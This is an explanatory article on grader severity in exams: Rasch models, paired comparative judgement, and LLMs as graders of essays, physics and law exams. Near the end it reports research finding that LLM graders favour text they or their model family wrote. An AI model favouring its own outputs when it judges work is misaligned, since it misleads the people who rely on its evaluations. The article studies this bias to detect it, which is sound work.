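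The standard deviation was 0.87 logits for candidates' ability, 0.33 for examiners' severity and 0.10 for task difficulty. Ability therefore made up about 87% of the combined variance of the three, severity 12% and difficulty 1%. Severity was roughly normally distributed, so hawks and doves were the two ends of a range and not separate types. The examiners fitted the model well, and only three of the 1,259 had an infit above 2. Candidates fitted less well, probably because the model gives each candidate a single ability, while a doctor can be good at cardiology and weak at neurology.

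Adjusting the marks would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates. Among the 10,145 candidates, 263 would have passed instead of failing and 156 would have failed instead of passing, raising the pass rate from 46.6% to 47.6%. The effect is small because every candidate saw ten examiners, so the effects of severe and lenient examiners largely cancelled out. The SD of the ten examiners' combined severity is only about 0.1 logits, compared with 0.33 for a script marked by one grader. The uncertainty in a candidate's total was also larger than most corrections. A candidate who scored exactly the pass mark of 41 could have had a true score anywhere from 35 to 47.

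Differences in severity between graders can affect scores more than differences between students do. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a 2008 study of a communication skills exam, in which Harasym and colleagues found that differences in grader severity accounted for 44% of the variability in scores and differences between students for 10.3%.

McManus and colleagues also tested whether examiners' severity is stable over time by estimating it separately from earlier and later sittings. The two estimates correlated at 0.60 for examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, but at only 0.13 for those who had seen fewer than 40. Much of this difference comes from noise in the estimates. After 50 candidates, an examiner's estimated severity had a standard error of 0.19 logits, more than half the standard deviation between examiners. If each grader in an AI study reads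 only a few dozen scripts, the severity estimates will be at least as imprecise, unless graders mark each script on several questions or criteria.

The researchers advised against telling examiners that they were hawks (strict) or doves (lenient), since a steady bias is easier to correct than one that an examiner is trying to fix. They preferred to pair a hawk with a dove so that the exam could keep using raw marks. Researchers could pair graders this way in an AI study if they knew the graders' severity from earlier work.

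### Corrected marks against a known standard

The medical study can't show that the corrected results were better, because nobody knew which candidates deserved to pass. Correction clearly helped in the simulation by MacKay and colleagues, but Sunkavalli found a smaller gain with LLM graders and real essays. On essays not used to calculate the correction, the typical error without correction was 191 points out of 1,000. Subtracting each grader's average deviation on 10 anchor essays reduced it to 167, or to 160 with 100 anchors. Adjusting for spread as well reduced it to 154.

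Most of the error therefore remained, even though these graders differed in severity far more than trained human graders usually do. Some of the error was probably in the human marks, which came from websites where students submit practice essays. The rest was disagreement about particular essays.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar remainder in human ratings of 1,600 news summaries. After a Rasch model had allowed for the summary, the rater and the criterion, ratings on a five-point scale still differed from the expected ratings by about 0.9 points. The researchers averaged these differences for each summary to find which summaries were hard to judge. An exam study could do this separately for AI and student scripts. Larger differences for the AI scripts would suggest that graders agree less about machine writing, even if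 its average mark is the same.

### Human ratings in AI evaluation

Human ratings are common in AI research well beyond exams, and researchers usually average them without correction. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) argues that this is riskier in AI research than in large testing programmes, which have big pools of experienced graders. AI companies often rely on small groups of temporary workers, so a few unusual raters can shift the result.

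One reanalysis examined 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen raters judged summaries from 19 sources, including human writers and several kinds of AI model, on four criteria, each scored on a seven-level scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. When two people rated the same summary, their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 to 0.50.

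The ranking of the AI systems changed after the correction. On raw averages, a system trained on human-written news summaries came second and one trained with human feedback came third. The two swapped places in a Rasch-type model without rater terms, and the order changed more when the researchers included rater severity. Rater 10 was among those who had rated the human-feedback system severely. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages could lead developers to choose the wrong system.

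There are two reasons to doubt that severity explains the new ranking. First, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a severe rater should have lowered every source by about the same amount. Second, the researchers had to fit a separate model for each source, because the data could not support one model with a term for source. Each model has its own zero point, and a shift in it would move a source up or down the ranking even if its summaries were no better or worse. The researchers call the results a proof of concept.

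Researchers comparing AI with students should fit a single model to all the scripts, with a term for AI authorship, so that the adjusted marks are on one scale. If they fit separate models to the AI and student scripts, with average grader severity set to zero in each, the two sets of adjusted marks are comparable only if the same graders marked both.

### Models with fewer assumptions

The basic many-facet model lets graders differ only in severity. Wang (2025) points out in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* that the model assumes all graders are competent to judge the work. It would give a grader who barely read the scripts the same weight as a careful one.

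Generalised versions of these models estimate how sharply each grader distinguishes good scripts from weak ones, and give more weight to the graders who do this better. Researchers can also give each grader separate thresholds, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did. If a grader's thresholds are far apart, most scripts land in the middle levels, so the spread of the thresholds measures the grader's central tendency.

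Hierarchical rater models address a different weakness of the basic model, in which a hundred graders marking just one essay would make the candidate's ability look almost exactly known. A hierarchical model works in two steps. The candidate's ability and the question's difficulty determine how good the answer is, and then each grader scores it with some severity and error. Extra graders reduce the uncertainty only in the second step. In AI studies, this separates how good a particular answer was from how good the AI's answers generally are.

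The model that Mignemi and colleagues published in 2026 combines these ideas and lets a grader's severity vary from script to script. It also includes two effects of marking order. The previous script can influence how severely a grader marks the next one, and graders can become better or worse at telling scripts apart as they mark more.

The researchers tested the model on smells, which people judge very differently. One hundred people each rated ten odours on four scales. The researchers compared models by a score that estimates how well each would predict new ratings, with lower being better. A model in which raters differed in severity and consistency scored 11,159. Letting severity vary from odour to odour, and odours vary from scale to scale, reduced the score to 9,660. Adding the order effects reduced it only to 9,646. Raters became better at distinguishing odours over the first eight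 or so, which supports giving exam graders some practice scripts. But even the largest estimates of one odour's influence on the next were too uncertain to rule out zero.

Exam graders with a rubric probably vary less than people rating the smell of chemicals, so the gains may be smaller. A small study also has too little data to estimate so many terms. With five graders and 60 scripts, a model with terms for severity and extra severity towards AI text is about the most complex the data can support.

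All these models assume that a grader's marks on different criteria are independent evidence once the modelled effects are accounted for. Rubric marks often violate this assumption. If a grader's overall impression influences the mark on each criterion (the halo effect), five criteria may provide little more information than one overall mark, and the adjusted marks will look more precise than they are.

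### Shared bias and poor fit

These models are no better than simple averages at detecting a bias that every grader shares, such as a preference for fluent prose. Detecting a shared bias requires a standard from outside the panel. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used one in *Rating the Raters* to measure the severity of nine LLMs that rated hateful comments. They fixed the comments' scores and the difficulty of the survey questions at values estimated from thousands of human annotators, so that each LLM's severity was relative to people and not to the other LLMs. An exam study could use proofs that someone has checked line by line, but no comparable standard exists for essays.

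Statisticians also disagree about what to do when marks don't fit the model. Followers of Rasch hold that data should fit, because this makes comparisons possible, and that a bad fit reveals a fault in the questions, the graders or the idea of what is being measured. Suppose that grader D separates strong scripts sharply from weak ones, while grader E gives everything a similar mark. D will be stricter on the weak scripts and E on the strong ones, so neither is stricter on every script. A Rasch advocate would retrain the graders or rewrite the rubric until the comparison between D and E no longer depended on the script. An item about genocide in the hate speech survey was handled in this way. Its five response levels did not work in the intended order, so they were reduced to two.

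Critics reply that real graders differ in consistency and that a model should reflect this. Mignemi and colleagues call the assumption of equal consistency potentially unrealistic and add terms that let consistency vary between graders. Marks from different graders then no longer count equally, which is harder to explain to a student who has lost a grade.

In an AI study, the marking is usually over before anyone checks the fit, so graders who fit badly can't be retrained. Dropping them is risky because a grader who is much harsher on AI text than on students' work will fit badly, and removing that grader would make the panel look more united about the AI than it was. Researchers should keep such graders, add the term for extra severity, and report the AI's lead with and without them.

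## Comparing answers in pairs instead of marking them

Researchers don't have to estimate severity if graders never give a mark. In comparative judgement, a grader reads two scripts and says which is better. Different graders compare each script with many others, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each script.

Severity cancels out because it affects both scripts in a pair equally. Suppose an AI script is worth 66 marks and a student script 64. A grader who is six marks too strict would give them 60 and 58, and one who is six marks too lenient would give them 72 and 70. Both would choose the AI script. Central tendency also does little harm, since it leaves the scripts in the same order.

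Comparing scripts in pairs does not remove a preference that favours one of the two. Suppose a grader would give an AI script 66 and a student's script 64, but takes three marks off anything that reads like AI writing. The AI script drops to 63, and the grader chooses the student's. A grader who likes length or fluent prose will favour whichever script has more of it. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, note that such influences are harder to check when graders only make choices. They cite an earlier study in which candidates' personalities and physical attractiveness influenced people comparing videos of an English speaking test.

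### From choices to a scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained how choices can measure quality. He assumed that the same piece of work seems better on some occasions than on others, and that a person picks whichever piece seems better at the time. If two pieces are close in quality, the worse one will sometimes win, so the share of wins shows how far apart they are. In the simplest version of his law, impressions of every piece vary equally and independently:

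quality gap = *z* × √2 × SD of impressions

Here *z* converts the win rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so a win rate of 76% gives a *z* of 0.71. If graders' impressions of a script have an SD of 4 marks, an AI that wins 76% of its comparisons is 0.71 × 1.41 × 4 = 4 marks better. If the SD is 8 marks, the same win rate means a lead of 8 marks. A high win rate can therefore come from a small difference in quality that graders detect consistently.

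Thurstone recognised that a generous mood would raise a person's opinion of both pieces. He also warned against applying his law of comparative judgment to a group of people "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. If half the graders always prefer AI style and half always reject it, the AI will win 50% of the time, the same result as if its scripts and the students' were equally good.

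Researchers now mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each script a positive number called its strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If quality is the logarithm of strength, this becomes:

log(chance that A wins / chance that B wins) = quality of A − quality of B

Quality is measured in logits, as in the Rasch model. When A's quality is 1 logit higher than B's, A's strength is 2.72 times B's, so A's chance of winning is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If two scripts are equally good but graders' liking for fluent prose adds 0.5 logits to the AI's script, it will win 62% of the time, and the extra wins will raise its estimated quality.

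Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). It usually gives results very similar to those from Thurstone's model, which uses a normal distribution.

The model can compare scripts that graders never compared directly, because the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. But if one group of scripts wins every comparison with the other, a larger gap between the groups always fits the data better. If an AI's scripts beat the students' every time, the AI would be clearly better, but the model could not estimate by how much.

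### Law professors' answers against an LLM's

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers to compare LLMs with contract law professors. The answers were short tutoring replies, not examination scripts. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, submitted questions of the kind students ask in office hours. The team chose 40, divided equally among cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes and policy.

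Each professor answered ten questions other professors had written. They were asked to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research if they could. Two Google systems also answered: Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook. Their prompts specified a length of about 90 words, the average for sample answers the professors had supplied.

The professors then graded the answers. They saw two at a time, anonymous and in random order, side by side, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as harmful to learning. In testing, a choice took about 45 seconds. The professors made 2,918 choices, and every pair included at least one LLM answer.

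| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate in human–LLM pairs | 75.9% | 74.8% | 24.7% |
| Average rate of harm flags | 3.4% | 3.6% | 12.1% |

The LLMs' combined win rate of 75.3% corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 logits. But the professors' individual win rates ranged from 3% to 51%, so the best professor was about level with the LLMs. All 16 graders preferred the LLMs overall, and the grader who favored them least chose them 56% of the time. The LLMs' lead was similar for all four kinds of question.

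The study relied mainly on harm flags to catch errors, and individual professors' flagging rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%. It had no separate check of legal accuracy, so an answer with a persuasive mistake that the graders missed could have won comparisons.

Longer answers won more often. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, which would raise an even chance of winning to 65%. Salinas and colleagues used length and six other features of the text, such as readability and confidence of tone, to predict which answer would win. The LLMs won more often than these features predicted, so length does not explain their whole lead. A preference for polished phrasing might still explain some of the rest, because seven automatic measures can't capture everything about style.

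When two professors compared the same two answers, one written by Gemini and one by a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on the other two categories. Salinas and colleagues attribute this to a shared professional standard, because agreement was higher than a minimum they calculated from the win rates. That minimum is too easy to exceed, because four graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time on average, while the minimum calculated from their win rates would average 37.5%.

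A better benchmark is the agreement expected by chance, as in Cohen's kappa. Two graders who each choose Gemini 76% of the time would agree by chance 63.5% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Only the agreement on policy is far above that. Stronger evidence for a shared standard is that the professors chose a colleague's answer more often when that colleague had done well with other graders.

The graders did not know who wrote each answer, but they knew the study was comparing professors with LLMs. The team warned them that encouragement in an answer did not mean an LLM had written it, because many professors had offered encouragement too. The team did not report asking the graders to guess the source, so we can't tell how often they recognised AI style.

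The professors might also have written better answers with more time. Only 16 of the 60 invited took part, and 38% of those 16 taught at the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of those invited. The 2,918 choices also involved only 153 human answers, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of choices involving different answers would.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model when the professors graded its answers in August 2025. To rank newer models, the team used another LLM, Llama-4 Maverick, as the grader, after finding that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. Llama-4 Maverick ranked Claude Opus 4.7 highest and every AI system above the average professor.

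### How many comparisons a study needs

Most evidence about the reliability of comparative judgement comes from education. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, three quarters of them from education research. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability, the share of variance in the scores that is not due to estimation error:

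reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

Its median was 0.91. The researchers also randomly divided the graders into two groups, fitted the model to each group's choices and correlated the two sets of scores. The median of this split-halves reliability was lower, at 0.79, partly because each group's scores are based on only half the data.

Kinnear and colleagues conclude that ten comparisons per script are generally enough, so a study with 100 scripts needs 1,000 comparisons. Because each comparison involves two scripts, each script appears about 20 times. They quote an earlier analysis of 49 datasets, which found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 appearances per script and 0.90 takes 26 to 37.

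Whether comparing scripts in pairs is a good use of graders' time depends on how long the scripts are. Benton and Gallacher studied 150 GCSE English essays of about 500 words. One comparison took 3.5 minutes, while marking one essay took about 7, which they estimated from examiners' recollections. They tested each method by correlating its scores with the same candidates' results in other English assessments.

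| Method | Minutes per essay | Correlation with English language coursework | Correlation with English literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One standardised mark | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two standardised marks | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Pairs chosen at random | 23 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Comparing essays in pairs took longer than triple marking and predicted other results about as well as double marking. The conditions favoured comparison, because the people comparing essays had marked this exam paper before and the markers had not. Essay length had about the same relationship with scores under both methods.

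Benton and Gallacher also turned existing marks into artificial comparisons by counting the essay with the higher mark as the winner. When the number of judgements per essay was the same, the artificial and real comparisons predicted other results about equally well (0.56 and 0.65). The benefit therefore seemed to come from combining many judgements in a model that removed differences in graders' severity, rather than from reading two essays side by side.

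At 3.5 minutes each, 1,000 comparisons would take 58 hours, five times as long as marking 100 essays once. Comparing pairs is more practical when the answers are as short as the law professors'. Comparing whole exam scripts can resemble marking them. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements?* describes pilot exercises in which people mostly compared scripts question by question and gave more weight to questions worth more marks.

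### Adaptive pairing

Software can try to save time by pairing scripts with similar results so far, because a close comparison is more informative than one with an obvious winner. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays that 23 teachers and examiners judged this way.

Such figures can be misleading because adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data, as Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*. A script that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then mostly paired with other early winners. It rarely faces a script from the bottom of the ranking, so it has little chance of a loss that would show its score is too high. Chance differences can therefore spread the scores out,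 and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences between scripts.

Adaptive pairing of the GCSE essays gave a reported reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairing, but the adaptive scores predicted other results slightly less well (0.51 compared with 0.58). Kinnear and colleagues found that, among studies with similar numbers of comparisons per script, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it.

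*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive because of this problem, and that No More Marking, another company, stopped investigating an adaptive system. Random pairing is safer for an AI study. Researchers who need adaptive pairing should have a second group of graders make separate comparisons and check how closely the two sets of scores agree.

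### Pass marks and degree classes

If every script in a study were ten marks better, graders would make the same choices and the scores would still centre on zero. Winning 75% of comparisons with students therefore can't show that an AI earned a First, or even that it passed.

Researchers can convert scores into marks by including anchor scripts whose marks several graders have already agreed on. If an anchor worth 58 scores −0.5 logits and one worth 68 scores 1.5, each logit is worth about five marks, and an AI script that scores 0.9 would get 65, an upper second. A real study would need more anchors, especially near the pass mark and the class boundaries.

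Exam researchers use a related method to keep standards consistent between sittings. In *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement*, experienced judges compared scripts from different sittings of a test to estimate which version was harder and by how much. For mathematics, their estimate was close to the one from traditional statistical methods.

Anchors also bring grader severity back into the results. If the graders who marked the anchors were two marks too strict, every AI and student mark on the converted scale will be about two marks too low.

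## Machine graders: automated essay scoring and language models

Double marking, anchor scripts and paired comparisons all take a lot of graders' time, and an LLM can do the reading far more cheaply. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) put the cost of marking 1,000 student papers at $1 to $120, depending on the model, in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*. If one machine marked every script, no candidate would gain or lose by being assigned a lenient or severe grader. But an AI study would then use one AI system to judge another, so researchers need to know whether the machine's marks can replace human marks on both students' work and AI work.

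### From counting commas to prompting a model

In 1966 Ellis Page described a program called Project Essay Grade. A computer couldn't measure the quality of an argument, so Page had it count features that tend to accompany good writing, such as length, commas and uncommon words. He used regression to find the weights that best reproduced human marks on a set of essays, and the program applied those weights to new essays.

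The Educational Testing Service (ETS) began using its e-rater program to score essays for the GMAT, a business school admissions test, in 1999. Its features were closer to what teachers look for, including grammatical errors, organisation and vocabulary suited to the topic, but their weights still came from human marks. E-rater replaced one of the two human readers, and a second person read the essay if the program and the first reader differed by more than one point on a six-point scale.

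In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation ran a public competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), using school students' answers to eight questions. The winning program's agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was about 0.81. Such programs need hundreds of human-marked answers to each question, and few university exams have that many.

An LLM can grade answers with only a prompt, but early LLMs were poor graders. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) cites quadratic weighted kappas (QWKs) of 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and 0.30 for Llama 2 on the ASAP answers, compared with 0.82 for a program trained on them.

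### When agreement is good enough

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out the rules ETS used to decide whether a program was fit for use:

- The QWK and the correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, the point at which they share about half their variance.
- Agreement should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human graders.
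- Average machine and human scores should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations overall, and by no more than 0.10 within any important group of candidates.

In an AI study, the AI's scripts are such a group. If marks have a standard deviation of 8, the last rule allows the machine grader's average mark for the AI scripts to differ from the human graders' average by at most 0.8 marks.

If essay length correlated with human marks at 0.70, a program could meet the correlation threshold just by counting words, and rescaling the counts would match the average and spread of the human marks. Critics of automated scoring made this objection long before LLMs. In *Stumping e-rater*, Powers and colleagues (2002) invited people to write essays that would fool the program, and one of them got a top score by repeating the same text dozens of times. Les Perelman, a writing teacher, argued in 2014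 that the systems tested on the ASAP answers largely rewarded length.

LLMs' marks depend on more than word counts, but they still follow the surface features of the writing more closely than human marks do. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of psychology assignments, such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, and reduced them to six dimensions. These dimensions and the university together explained 11% of the variance in staff marks and 32–37% of the variance in each LLM's marks. Length was about as strongly related to the staff's marks as to the LLMs'. Sentence complexity raised the LLMs' marks but had no detectable relationship with the staff's.

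### Undergraduate essays

The most thorough test of LLMs on university essays used the same 761 assignments. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on a fifth of the assignments. The prompts varied in how much of the rubric they included, what information they gave about the usual spread of grades and how the model was told to decide on a mark. Each model then marked the remaining assignments with its most accurate prompt. The highest QWK between model and staff marks was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, all below the 0.70 threshold.

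The LLMs gave work that staff had marked below 50 an average of 11.6 marks too many, and First-class work 11.9 too few. Two assignments that staff placed ten marks apart came out only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. Part of this would happen with any grader who agrees imperfectly with the staff:

gap in machine marks = gap in staff marks × correlation × (spread of machine marks / spread of staff marks)

If a grader's marks had the same spread as the staff's and a correlation of 0.45 with them, a ten-mark gap in the staff's marks would shrink to 4.5 marks on average. The LLMs' marks had only 46% to 83% of the staff's spread, which shrank the gap further. Stretching the marks afterwards didn't make them more accurate. Adding a constant 3.9 marks to Claude's marks cut their average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7, but stretching them to match the staff's spread raised it to 7.6 because it also increased the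 errors on individual assignments.

Using several models didn't help much either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent, and their average was no more reliable than the best single model. Agreement among the models was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, even though they agreed least with the staff there. But each assignment had only one staff mark. If that mark was five too high, three accurate models would all have appeared to undermark the work, so some of the shared error may come from the staff marks.

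### Strict models, lenient models and new versions

The results of a study with one machine grader depend on that model's severity. Sunkavalli had 12 LLMs mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, three times each. Compared with the human marks, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3, was 30 points too generous on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 189 points too harsh, a spread of 219 points. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180, so the ETS rule would allow a difference of up to 27 points. Only one of the 12 models was within that limit.

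Correlations with the human marks did not reveal this, since they lay between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12. Trained human graders differ much less in severity. On four sets of ASAP essays, the two human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the LLMs' highest and lowest averages differed by 15% to 33%.

Severity also changed whenever a newer version replaced an older one. The largest of five such changes came with the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which lowered marks by 133 points. If a university had used the old version one year and the new one the next, its students would have seemed to get worse by three quarters of a standard deviation. The provider of another model withdrew access to it midway through the study. An AI study should therefore mark all its scripts with one version in a short period and keep the output. A longer study can check for changes in severity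 by marking the same essays again. Doing this with 20 essays would have detected four of the five changes, but the smallest, of 19 points, would have needed about 100.

Using 30–100 anchor essays can correct most of a model's severity, but its marks for individual essays remain inaccurate. After a correction based on 100 anchors, one of the stricter models still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass line, judged by the human marks. Averaging a model's marks over several runs makes them more stable but no closer to the human marks.

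### Questions with a right answer

LLMs grade better when a question has an answer they can check. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a team at Durham University had five LLMs grade three kinds of physics work. On 771 answers to university exam questions, with no solution supplied, the models' marks had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 with the question setters' marks. On 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.85 without the official solution and 0.82 to 0.89 with it. The models also ranked plots made by students and by AI much as human graders did.

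The models relied heavily on whatever solution they received. With no solution, the average error of their combined marks was 13% of the available marks. It rose to 32% when the team supplied a false solution, made, for example, by flipping a sign or doubling a number.

On short physics essays, by contrast, no model's ranking of the 55 scripts agreed with the human ranking better than chance, and the models' marks averaged about 14 below the human ones. When the team added five example scripts with their human marks to the prompt, the average error of the combined marks fell from 13.4 to 3.2, below the 6.8 marks by which two human graders typically differed. The ranking was still no better than chance.

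The LLMs' low error is weak evidence that they can judge essays, because these scripts vary little in quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1.2 marks, compared with 4.7 for one grader's random error, so the average of five graders' marks has a standard deviation across scripts of about √(1.2² + 4.7²/5), or 2.4 marks. A grader who gave every script the average mark of 66 without reading it would have been off by about two marks, a smaller error than the LLMs made. The human graders also barely agreed on the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.05.

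Fox and colleagues had a better human benchmark because two examiners independently marked each of 32,534 answers to GCSE-style mock exams. The LLMs received the question, the mark scheme, the answer, a one-line instruction and an image of any handwriting.

| Subject | Best model | QWK between model and an examiner | QWK between the two examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
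| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A machine can agree with two examiners more closely than they agree with each other, because each examiner's mark combines a judgement that examiners share with an error of their own. If QWK is treated as a correlation, an examiner who correlates with the shared judgement at 0.806 will correlate with a similar examiner at 0.806 × 0.806, or 0.65. A machine that correlates with the shared judgement at 0.93 will correlate with each examiner at 0.93 × 0.806, or 0.75. The English result therefore suggests that GPT-5.5 was less erratic than a single examiner, though it doesn't show that the shared judgement was right.

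The table also somewhat overstates how well LLMs performed, since it shows only the best model in each subject, and the English result is based on only eight questions. The three researchers work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the answers. Still, most of the models they tested came close to the examiners' level of agreement, and cheap models often did as well as expensive ones.

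### Law exams with a detailed rubric

Law exams combine long answers with fairly specific expectations about what a good answer contains. Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Machines*, had GPT-5 mark final exams from four courses at leading US law schools and compared its marks with the professors'. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading law exams, reports that across 205 student scripts, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 depending on the exam when GPT-5 had the professor's rubric, and from 0.66 to 0.80 when it had none. It also reports that agreement did not improve when GPT-5 scored each element of the rubric separately or compared scripts in pairs.

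One professor marked a question twice, and the two sets of marks were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, although the difference was not statistically significant. Daniel Schwarcz, a member of the team, said in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) that researchers don't yet know whether AI grades exams as reliably as people do.

Al Zubaer and colleagues tested 27 LLMs as graders of German law exams. With a sample solution and a rubric, the best QWK was 0.91 for 16 scripts in public law and 0.60 for 71 in criminal law. The criminal law answers were written at home and were about four times as long. The criminal law rubric was also less authoritative, because a legal expert had reconstructed it from the instructor's notes, while the public law instructor had written his own.

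### Why the verdicts differ

| Work marked | Source | Human benchmark | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology assignments | Corsi and colleagues | One moderated mark | QWK 0.35–0.62, by university |
| Brazilian practice essays | Sunkavalli | One set of marks from essay-correction websites | Correlation 0.56 |
| Physics exam answers | Durham physics team | The person who set the question | Rank correlation 0.70 |
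| Physics essays | Durham physics team | Average of five graders | Rank correlation 0.15 |
| GCSE-style answers | Fox and colleagues | Two independent examiners | QWK 0.74–0.86, by subject |
| US law exams | Cope and colleagues | The professor whose rubric the model used | Correlation 0.93 |

Task type explains much of this range, but not all of it. The LLMs did much better on GCSE English than on the psychology assignments, even though both involve extended writing. The information a model is given about the particular question probably matters too. The law rubrics and GCSE mark schemes describe what an answer to each question should do, while the psychology rubrics set out each university's general criteria and covered 87 different assignments. Giving the models the full psychology rubrics improved none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks.

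*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measured the effect of removing parts of a rubric. Six LLM configurations graded AI-written answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Removing the criteria and levels but keeping the official answer left the reliability between graders almost unchanged, at 0.89. Removing the official answer as well reduced reliability to 0.63 and raised marks by 7% of the marks available. Lin used no human graders, so the reliability figures measure agreement among the LLMs, not whether their marks were correct.

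The choice of human benchmark can change the result even if the machine's marks stay the same. Nagl describes a 1968 study of 17 US law professors in which one professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58 and the average of all 17 professors' marks had a reliability of 0.96. A machine's expected correlation with a benchmark is its correlation with true quality multiplied by the square root of the benchmark's reliability. If the machine's correlation with quality is 0.90, its expected correlation is about 0.69 with one of those professors and 0.88 with the average. Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting how well a human grader agrees with the same benchmark.

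A benchmark can also favour the machine. Cope and colleagues compared GPT-5 with the professor whose rubric it was using. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports team member Eric Posner's view that a more structured rubric brings the machine closer to a particular professor's approach. Another professor might have agreed less with both GPT-5 and the first professor.

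The choice of statistic also affects how well the LLMs appear to grade. The average of the three LLMs' marks, weighted by accuracy, was off by 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but the QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham, where marks are more bunched. Agreement also looks better on total marks than on single questions. Habibullah and colleagues found that the rank correlation for the total was typically 0.20 higher than for the weakest question on one computer science exam and 0.12 higher on another.

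An AI grader's marks can also correlate highly with a human's and still be biased enough to matter. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark handwritten computer graphics exams and compared its marks on 20 of them with his own. The correlation was 0.97, but Claude's marks averaged 0.68 out of 20 higher than his, which is equivalent to 3.4 out of 100, or about two-thirds of GPT-4's five-mark lead at Reading.

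### Machine graders and AI-written answers

The evidence on psychology, GCSE and law exams comes from students' scripts. Researchers evaluating AI need to know whether machine graders are equally accurate on scripts written by AI. They might not be, for several reasons.

One bias of LLM graders is self-preference, in which an LLM overrates text from itself or its own family of models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that LLMs scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models trained to recognise their own text favoured it more.

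A rubric may reduce models' bias towards their own answers. In Lin's main experiment, versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 exam questions and then marked all the answers against rubrics. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the grading models for only 0.2%. Lin found no sign that either family favoured its own answers.

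Researchers can check for self-preference by having models from two families mark the same scripts. Suppose that models X and Y each wrote a set of answers and then marked both sets:

| | Answers by X | Answers by Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by X | 72 | 66 | +6 |
| Marked by Y | 68 | 68 | 0 |

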